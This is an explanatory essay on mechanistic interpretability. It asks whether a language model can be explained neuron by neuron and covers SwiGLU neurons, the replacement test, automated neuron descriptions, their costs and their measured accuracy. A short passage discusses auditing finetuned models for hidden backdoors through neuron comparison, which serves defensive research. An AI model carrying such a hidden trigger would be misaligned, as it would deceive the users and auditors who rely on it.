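# Can a Neural Network Be Explained One Neuron at a Time?

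## What would it mean to explain a whole model neuron by neuron?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on a set of examples. Engineers choose the arithmetic and the training data but not the weights, and inspecting the weights one at a time reveals very little about why the network produces one output rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies finished networks to try to work out how they compute their outputs.

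One of the oldest proposals in interpretability is to explain what each neuron in a network does, then combine the explanations into an account of the whole network. A neuron is a small unit of the network that outputs a single number. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this proposal to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that individual nerve cells are the working units of the nervous system. They explain that it lost favor because researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

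The proposal came back in 2026. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current language models are understandable as they stand. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers connected with Anthropic's fellowship program, used *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to answer three standard objections to studying neurons. Others have disputed parts of this work. The dispute involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether single neurons have good explanations. Even if they do, it is still an open question whether good explanations of all the neurons would amount to a good explanation of the model.

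### From one neuron to a transformer

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products, usually together with a constant (the bias). It then passes the sum through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. So the neuron outputs

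a = relu(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and the number a is its activation on that input. The bend in the function is essential. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and no weighted sum can detect something as simple as "exactly one of these two switches is on."

Language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in small pieces called tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately and contains the neurons.

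Every block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ here stands for the output of the attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ for the output of the MLP block. The stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream is a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, and layers affect one another only by that route.

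The original MLP block is two matrix multiplications with a ReLU between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives it as

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Each column of W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching row of W₂ holds that neuron's output vector. In the model that Shazeer used for testing, the stream had 768 numbers at each position and each MLP block had 3,072 neurons. When a neuron activates, the block multiplies the neuron's output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The output vector is fixed after training, so only the amount added varies. An explanation of a neuron therefore covers both what makes it activate and what it then adds. Researchers can examine the output vector without running any text through the model.

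### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current open models use a slightly different neuron. Shazeer tested MLP blocks in which every neuron computes two weighted sums instead of one and multiplies them together, after passing one of them (the gate) through a nonlinearity. The best-known version is SwiGLU. In the notation of Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a SwiGLU neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

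to the residual stream, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smoothed ReLU. The neuron's activation is the product of the first two factors, and w_out is its output vector. The extra sum needs a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total size equal. The gated model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 against 1.677 for the ReLU version. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence." *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted SwiGLU.

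For interpretation, the main consequence is that activations can now be strongly negative. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive. A SwiGLU neuron has four cases, depending on the signs of its two sums:

| Gate sum | Other sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | −4 | −11.4 |
| −3 | 4 | −0.57 |
| −3 | −4 | 0.57 |

When the gate sum is positive, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as the other sum. When the gate sum is negative, the gate is nearly closed because Swish never drops below about −0.28, so the activation is small unless the other sum is large.

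A negative activation adds the reverse of the output vector, which can mean something quite different from the vector itself. Researchers have therefore begun to treat the two signs as separate units, the neuron's positive and negative poles. Cammarata counts poles this way, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata's essay, defines them as "each sign of a neuron's activation." Neither pole is more real than the other, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out swaps the neuron's positive and negative activations without changing what it adds to the stream on any input. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that acts through its negative pole. It raises the token "John" both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation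 is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

Even a pole can be too coarse a unit, since each pole combines two of the four sign cases. Gerstner and Schütze ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined a neuron in its last layer whose output vector points toward the word "again." In 67.7 percent of cases the gate sum was positive and the other sum negative, and the strongest of these activations tended to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later." In 17.34 percent both sums were negative, which makes the activation positive, and the strongest of these came where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once." When both sums were positive the activation was also positive, but they found no obvious pattern. The neuron's largest positive activations came from this last case, so someone who looked only at them would have missed the pattern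 in the case where both sums were negative.

### Why start from neurons at all

A vector of 3,072 neuron activations is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Geometrically, the point could be described just as well along other sets of directions. The argument for using the neuron axes is that the network's own arithmetic treats them differently from other directions.

By contrast, Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special standing. Someone could rotate the stream's coordinates, so that each new coordinate is a blend of the old ones, and make the matching change in every weight matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it. The new model would give the same outputs as the old one on every input. The question of what coordinate 412 stands for may therefore have no answer.

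The same trick fails inside the MLP block, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the axes changes the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that applying an activation function "breaks the symmetry," and it reserves the word "neuron" for axes that are special in this way.

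The contrast is a little less clean in practice. Some coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained versions of a 200-million-parameter model with random rotations between the stream and the layers. The outliers disappeared from the stream, and the model performed about as well as before. They suspect that Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, causes the outliers because it adjusts each coordinate separately. The model does not need these special coordinates, which seem to be a side effect of training, but an MLP block does need its neurons.

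None of this guarantees that a neuron has a meaning a person would recognize. The 2022 paper states that a privileged basis is only a minimal condition that makes it worth asking whether neurons have such meanings. A model's concepts may still lie along other directions, each spread over many neurons.

### Faithful, decomposable, global

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and step through the calculation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a single solution. Decomposability, the property relevant to explaining a model neuron by neuron, means that "each input, parameter, and calculation" has an intuitive explanation.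 Lipton's example is a decision tree in which one node stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

No one could simulate a large language model by hand, so the natural hope is decomposability, which would let a person understand the model one piece at a time without ever grasping it all at once. But Lipton's definition covers only the pieces, and explaining the whole model also requires a rule for combining them. Lipton also warned that the meaning of a weight in a linear model can depend on which other inputs the model has. In a model that predicts flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. The warning applies equally to neurons, since the meaning of one neuron can depend on which others are present.

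The second demand is that the explanation be faithful to how the model computes its outputs. Plausibility is not evidence of this, since a neuron that activates on legal text may have no effect on how the model handles it. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the network as the explanation suggests and checking whether its behavior changes as expected. Hornischer and Leitgeb did this with a small digit-recognition network in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025). They scored each neuron by how strongly it counted for or against each digit. For images of a given digit, they pushed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against it in the opposite direction from their normal activation. The network changed its answer every time, for every digit except 1. This test is fairly easy to pass, because many kinds of damage would make a network misread an image. A harder test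 was to make the network read other images as one chosen digit, which worked about 60 percent of the time for most digits.

Third, the account should be global, meaning that it should explain the model's complete decision logic. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of explanation from explanations of a single decision, such as a clinician might want for one scan, and from explanations of a whole class of cases. A global account of a language model would have to hold on all inputs, including strange ones that nobody has tried.

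An account can meet some of these demands and fail others. The complete list of weights is faithful and covers the whole model, but no one can understand it. A short label for every neuron would also cover the whole model and be easy to understand, but the labels could be wrong about what the neurons contribute. A careful study of how a model completes one sentence can be faithful and easy to understand, but it may not explain how the model completes other sentences.

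### The replacement test

The three demands together suggest a procedure:

1. Write a description of each neuron.
2. For a given input, work out from the description alone what the neuron's activation should be.
3. Put the predicted number in place of the real one, for every neuron at once, and run the rest of the model as usual.
4. Compare the outputs with those of the untouched model, over as wide a range of inputs as possible.

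If the outputs match, the descriptions contain everything about the neurons that mattered on those inputs. Attention heads and other parts that are not neurons keep running as before, so the descriptions do not explain them.

For a language model, step 4 compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. The standard measure is the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t))

where P is the original model's distribution, Q is the changed model's, and the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two are identical. Say the original model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and the changed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23. Both models still prefer "is," so a test that checked only the top choice would have found no difference.

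A match means little if the neurons hardly mattered in the first place. A neuron with almost no effect on the output will pass with any description. To see what is at stake, researchers first remove the neuron, which they call ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some body of text. Zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues caution that it can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. With the ablated model as the floor, a description's score is the share of the damage that it repairs:

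score = (output with predictions − output with ablation) / (original output − output with ablation)

Here "output" means whatever quantity the researcher chooses to track. A score of 1 means the predicted activations do as well as the real ones, and 0 means they do no better than removing the neuron. Arora and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to judge circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behavior on a task.

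In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire ran a version of this test on single neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They ablated a neuron, then filled in activations another model had simulated from a written description. On passages where the neuron fired strongly, the simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the damage the researchers counted as repairable. The full procedure is much more demanding because it replaces all the neurons together and includes their weak activations.

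### A network where it works

For a very small network, anyone can carry out the whole test on paper. XOR, or "exclusive or," takes two inputs that are each 0 (off) or 1 (on) and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

A = relu(x₁ + x₂)
B = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = A − 2B

Describe A as "how many inputs are on" and B as "1 if both are on, otherwise 0." The descriptions predict these activations:

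| x₁ | x₂ | A: how many are on | B: both are on | A − 2B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions equal the real activations in every row, so replacing the neurons with their predictions doesn't change the output. The output weights give the rule for combining the parts, which is to count the inputs that are on and subtract 2 if both are. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. This explanation is faithful and decomposable, and it covers all four input combinations.

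A small error in one neuron's description can break the explanation. Suppose someone had described A as "1 if at least one input is on, otherwise 0." This correctly states when A fires, and a person who looked only at which inputs activate the neuron could easily settle on it. But the output also depends on how strongly A fires. In the last row, the description gives 1 where the real activation is 2, so the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

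Different ablation methods can suggest different roles for the same neuron. Setting B to zero changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last row is wrong, which correctly suggests that B matters when both inputs are on. Setting B to its average over the four inputs, 0.25, changes the outputs to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so every row is wrong, including the three in which B was inactive.

The account is also global only over the inputs it was written for. If the inputs are 3 and 0, A is 3, B is 2 and the output is −1, although a person might well say that exactly one input is on. One can rule out such inputs for XOR, but not for a language model, because its users can type whatever they like.

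### What such an account would be good for

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared explaining a model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They wanted to do this because makers and users of large models keep discovering abilities and problems, some of them harmful, years after training. Sharkey and colleagues list several uses, including monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting its behavior in untested situations. Testing a model from the outside can show only how it behaved on the inputs that people tried.

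Some of these uses do not need a complete account. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of finetuned models, which had received additional training, with the same neurons in the original models. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that finetuning had introduced, such as backdoors, which only certain inputs trigger. An auditor doing this needs to find only the few neurons that reveal the behavior.

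Showing that a model has no hidden behavior is much harder, and is the reason people want a global account. An auditor who has explained half the neurons cannot rule out a backdoor in the other half. The 2022 paper on superposition similarly argues that useful statements about a model's safety require accounts that hold across the full range of inputs, including those beyond the range seen in training. Even with a correct description of every neuron, the auditor would still need to work out what the neurons do together, because neurons that each look harmless could combine to produce harmful behavior.

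## How are neurons described, and can it be done for all of them?

The replacement test requires a description of every neuron, and even a modest language model has hundreds of thousands. Researchers used to write these descriptions by hand. They collected the inputs on which a neuron was most active and guessed what those inputs had in common. To automate this, they needed a way to generate descriptions and measure how well each one fits. The first large-scale methods were for image networks, because large collections of labeled pictures already existed.

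### Matching neurons to labeled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, studied convolutional networks, which apply each neuron at many positions across an image. The result is a coarse map of activations for each neuron. They compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. The method has four steps:

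1. Run the network on all the images and record each neuron's map.
2. For each neuron, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions, and mark the regions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU): the area where the marked and labeled regions overlap, divided by the total area that they cover together.
4. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided the score is above 0.04.

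A threshold of 0.04 is low, since marked and labeled regions of the same size pass if they share only about 8 percent of their area. But high scores are impossible for some concepts, because each neuron's marked regions cover half a percent of all positions. If a concept fills 10 percent of the pixels, a neuron that fires only inside it can score at most about 0.05.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image network, and asked whether the label described most of them. For neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Broden had too few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons detect. Even in later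 layers, the method could only choose from Broden's labels, and it labeled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines."

The same method gave early evidence about whether neurons are special directions. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced them with random rotations of the same activations. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, although the rotated activations contained the same information. In this network, at least, neurons line up with human concepts far better than random directions do. Other, carefully chosen directions might still do better than the neurons.

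However, *Network Dissection* left most of each network unexplained. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best example neurons had an IoU of at most 0.3, and that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable neurons. It also objects that measuring overlap, unlike ablating a neuron, cannot show whether the network uses that neuron to recognize the concept.

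### Combining labels with logic

The scores may be low partly because single labels are too simple. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the overlap score but allowed descriptions that join several labels with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue." With 1,105 concepts to choose from, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to fill a formula with ten of them, too many to try, so they used beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one concept in every allowed way, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats.

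For the last convolutional layer of the image network ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas helped little. *Network Dissection* labeled one neuron "bullring," with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reached 0.17 by listing baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and several other places, and excluding football fields. The neuron apparently detects sports fields in general, which the data had no label for.

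Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 percent were polysemantic. Sometimes the formula didn't state what its concepts had in common, and they had to work it out themselves. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seem unrelated, but all three have vertical rails. A long list of labels can therefore make a neuron look more mixed than it is.

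They also applied the method to a small language network that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Several neurons used crude shortcuts. One fired for "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not. The better a formula explained a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active, with a correlation of −0.60. So a neuron can be easy to explain because it does something too simple for the task. In the image network, however, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

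### Having GPT-4 write the descriptions

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a language model might use, so a method for language models needs an open vocabulary. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write descriptions in ordinary English. They studied GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), treats their work as the starting point for most later methods. It went as follows:

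1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and collect the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens of these texts, each with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some test excerpts without the activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

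Step 3 is the simulation. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the average weighted by those probabilities is the predicted activation. With s for the simulated activations, a for the real ones, and a bar for an average, the score is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score uses just ten excerpts: five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strong excerpts are included because most neurons fire rarely, and a small random sample might contain no activity to predict.

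Correlation is a looser standard than the replacement test. It doesn't depend on scale, so simulated activations that are all half the right size still get a perfect score. In the XOR network, the predictions from the faulty description of neuron A have a correlation of 0.82 with the real activations, although they made one of the network's four outputs wrong.

Bills and colleagues also scored explanations by replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes this score as the share of mean ablation's effect on the model's output probabilities that the simulated activations undo. The effect is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Bills and colleagues considered this the better test, but it took a lot of compute. Correlation tracked it reasonably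 well, so they used correlation for most of their results.

### How well GPT-4 did

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, and OpenAI published a description and a score for every one. Most of the scores were poor, with an average of 0.151 according to a later paper by Choi and colleagues. In most layers, the most common scores were close to zero. A description with a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations.

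Reports differ on how many neurons had good descriptions. OpenAI reported that "over 1,000" scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 at the same threshold, or roughly 0.6 percent of the total, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure. The sometimes-quoted figure of 1.7 percent would be about 5,200 neurons, which is too many for a threshold of 0.8. It fits a threshold of about 0.7, since Atkinson and Feucht note that a score of 0.718 is higher than those of roughly 98.5 percent of the neurons. All these counts use the mix of strong and random excerpts. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons above 0.8 and found that even their descriptions were often wrong.

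OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists several exceptions from the project. One neuron fires on "had" when the text is about how things could have been different. Another fires on "together," but only after "get." A third fires when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. The same word activates these neurons in one context and not in another, which a simple table of the words that activate each neuron would miss.

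Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested that the two trends might have the same cause, since larger models have more layers and later layers may be harder to explain. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than the people OpenAI hired for comparison. More capable explainer models did better, and scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

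A neuron may score low because its description is bad, because the simulator used a good description badly, or because the neuron has no short description, and it is hard to tell which from the score. One of the project's experiments points toward the last possibility. Bills and colleagues searched a layer for directions that were easy to explain, by alternately writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit it better. In layer 10, the average score rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. The method could therefore give high scores when there was something simple to describe. But the search selected directions for high scores, so the result does not show that GPT-2 XL uses those directions in its computation.

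The descriptions cover only which text activates a neuron, so even a perfect score would not have established what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on periods could be making the next word more likely to be capitalized, or it could be counting sentences.

### Better descriptions

Later methods improved on each part of this procedure. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) changes the form of the description, so that it predicts how strongly a neuron fires as well as when. A linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts, for example

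s(x) = w₁ × P(dog | x) + w₂ × P(pet | x)

where P(dog | x) is the probability that input x contains a dog, as judged by a person or another model. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1. A picture that is almost certainly of a pet dog gets a prediction of nearly 4, and a picture of a cat gets about 1. An ordinary label such as "dogs and other pets" would not distinguish the two. The formula also needs no separate language model to turn words into numbers, although something still has to recognize dogs and pets.

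In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce kept the English sentences and improved how models write and select them. They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. For each sign, they searched a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for the strongest activations. They gave the explainer model 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted, which worked better than listing an activation value beside every token.

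The biggest gain came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best one. For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer's descriptions included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation," which scored 0.01, and "tokens with specific capitalized letters," which scored 0.28. Another listed word fragments such as "ab," "stab," "LAB" and "CAB," and scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues took the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions like those. They then had the trained model write 25 descriptions for every pole in Llama and kept the highest-scoring one for each.

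To make this practical, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the simulation. For each description, it predicted activations on 25 excerpts, 20 containing the pole's strongest activations and 5 chosen at random.

For comparison, a human expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons, one pole each, and could revise each description after seeing its score. The expert, one of the paper's authors, had scored highest among four experts in a trial. On fresh excerpts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

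The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 overstates the progress, because the two studies used different models, texts and simulators. Choi and colleagues also simulated activations by giving Bills and colleagues' prompt to a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the task. The same automatic descriptions then averaged 0.38 and the expert's averaged 0.34, so the automatic descriptions scored higher with either simulator. The trained simulator gave both higher scores, perhaps partly because it had learned connections between wording and activations that a human reader would not see. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The steady decline in later layers did not recur in Llama, where the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose.

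Describing both a neuron's positive and negative activations sometimes showed that the two were related. One neuron activated most negatively on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest, and most positively on text containing the word "east," including passages about the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers.

Other researchers have let the describing model run its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks that gives a language model tools to generate and edit pictures. The model can remove an object from a picture, check whether the neuron's activation drops, and use the result to plan its next experiment. This can test separately the effects of things that usually appear together, which a fixed set of pictures may not allow. Judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of artificial neurons with known functions to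 those of an earlier method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

*NeuronScope* (2026) describes polysemantic neurons, for which a single description tends to be too broad or incomplete. It treats the text that activates a neuron as a mixture of groups, each with its own concept, and splits the work among several language-model agents. The first agent writes broad guesses based on strongly activating text. The second breaks these guesses into simple parts, and the third groups the parts into distinct meanings. The last agent repeatedly revises the description of each meaning, using the neuron's activations as feedback. Goodfire also used agents to write neuron descriptions in its 2026 work.

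Researchers can also describe a neuron from its weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into parts that correspond to groups of words in the model's vocabulary. In a selection of direct comparisons, its descriptions were often more specific than those based on text that activates the neuron, especially for neurons that respond to grammar or formatting. A method that starts from weights is also less likely to miss something because it was rare in the sample of text.

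### What a complete catalog costs

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears to be the largest model with a published description of every neuron. Whether the same could be done for larger models depends on how much work it takes to produce the descriptions, to check them, and for a person to understand them.

Descriptions are now cheap to produce. Choi and colleagues spent $15,951 writing 25 descriptions for every pole and $5,174 simulating activations to choose the best. The total is about 4.6 cents per neuron, not counting the cost of running Llama over billions of tokens to find the activating text. Their human expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing one pole of every neuron would have taken about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

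Prices have probably fallen further, judging by estimates for learned features, which researchers find by training a second model on the first one's activations. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, or less than a tenth of a cent each. It put the cost at $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

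The number of neurons also grows more slowly than the size of the model, because widening a layer adds weights to every neuron as well as adding neurons. The table applies the price of 4.6 cents to other models and allows one minute for a person to read each description.

| Model | Neurons | Describing and scoring | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 307,200 | $14,000 | 5,100 hours |
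| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | $21,000 | 7,600 hours |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,293,760 | $106,000 | 38,000 hours |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6,709,248 | $309,000 | 112,000 hours |

Even the highest cost of describing and scoring is small compared with the cost of training such a model. But there can be far more learned features than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the two larger Llama models could easily require hundreds of millions of features, if not billions.

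Automation has reduced the cost of checking descriptions less than the cost of writing them. Scoring a description costs even more than producing it when the simulator is a leading model, according to Neuronpedia, an online catalog of model components. Choi and colleagues avoided this expense by training a small simulator, but their scores cover only 25 short excerpts per pole, mostly ones on which the pole is very active. The scores do not show whether a description predicts weak activations or what the neuron does to the model's output. People can check some of this, but slowly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which had crowd workers evaluate descriptions of neurons in image networks, limited its comparison to a few models and layers because of time and money.

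The full replacement test would cost much more, because it needs a prediction for every neuron on every excerpt. Choi and colleagues' simulator took about 2,900 GPU-hours to test 25 descriptions of each pole on 25 excerpts. At that rate, simulating both poles of every neuron on one excerpt of at most 95 tokens would take about 4.6 GPU-hours and cost about $8. Ten thousand excerpts would cost about $83,000, four times as much as the catalog, and would still be a tiny sample of what users might type.

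Automatically generated descriptions still take time to read. At one description a minute, a person would need almost four working years to read one for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, or almost eight to read one for each pole. More accurate descriptions can take even longer. "Bullring" takes a second to read, but the ten-concept formula that replaced it takes much longer, and a system like *NeuronScope* may replace one vague sentence with several precise ones.

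Software can reduce the number of descriptions a person has to read. Choi and colleagues built an interface that lets users search the descriptions and uses a language model to group neurons relevant to a question. This helped them find neurons behind known mistakes, although the groups were sometimes uninformative. Searching works well for someone who knows what to look for, but an auditor who wants to rule out hidden behavior would have to trust that the language model had not missed anything important in the other descriptions.

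Describing each neuron separately would still leave out how neurons interact. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. In nearly 102 billion of them, the two neurons are in different layers, so the earlier one can affect the later one through the residual stream. A person who spent one minute on each of the 105 billion pairs would need about 1.75 billion hours. At 4.6 cents each, automatic descriptions of the pairs would cost about $4.8 billion.

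Most pairs of neurons probably don't need a description, and a computer can rank them with little computation. According to OpenAI's notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the company released lists of the earlier and later neurons most strongly connected to each neuron in GPT-2 XL. The strength of a connection depends on how closely one neuron's output vector matches the other's input weights. But two strongly connected neurons may rarely interact if the first is usually inactive on the text where the second matters. Two neurons with no connection can also combine by adding to the same output.

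Another option is to describe groups of neurons by their joint effects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives a language model up to 100 pieces of text, along with Llama-3.1-8B's predictions before and after a small group of neurons is removed. The language model then describes what the group does, what kind of text it acts on, and how the predictions change without it.

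## Do the descriptions match what the neurons do?

OpenAI's catalog gives a description and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions with the highest scores, which users would naturally trust most. They checked whether each neuron fires on the text its description names, and whether the model uses the neuron to handle that kind of text. The descriptions did badly on both tests, partly for reasons that also affect newer methods.

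### Firing on the right text and nothing else

Huang and colleagues treated each description as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the description and on no other string. For example, "2001" and "the year before 2002" fit the description "years between 2000 and 2003," but "pizza" does not. Infinitely many strings can fit a description, so the test has to use a sample.

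The researchers picked 300 neurons at random from those with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid. To find text that the descriptions had left out, they searched a large collection of text for tokens on which each neuron fired, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the neuron's description.

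Precision is the share of the strings named by the description on which the neuron fires. It averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of the strings on which the neuron fires that the description names. It averaged 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The descriptions fit their own neurons far better than they fit randomly chosen neurons, with an average F1 of 0.56 compared with zero. But the neurons did not fire on about a third of the test strings that matched their descriptions, and half of the strings that made them fire were not covered by the descriptions.

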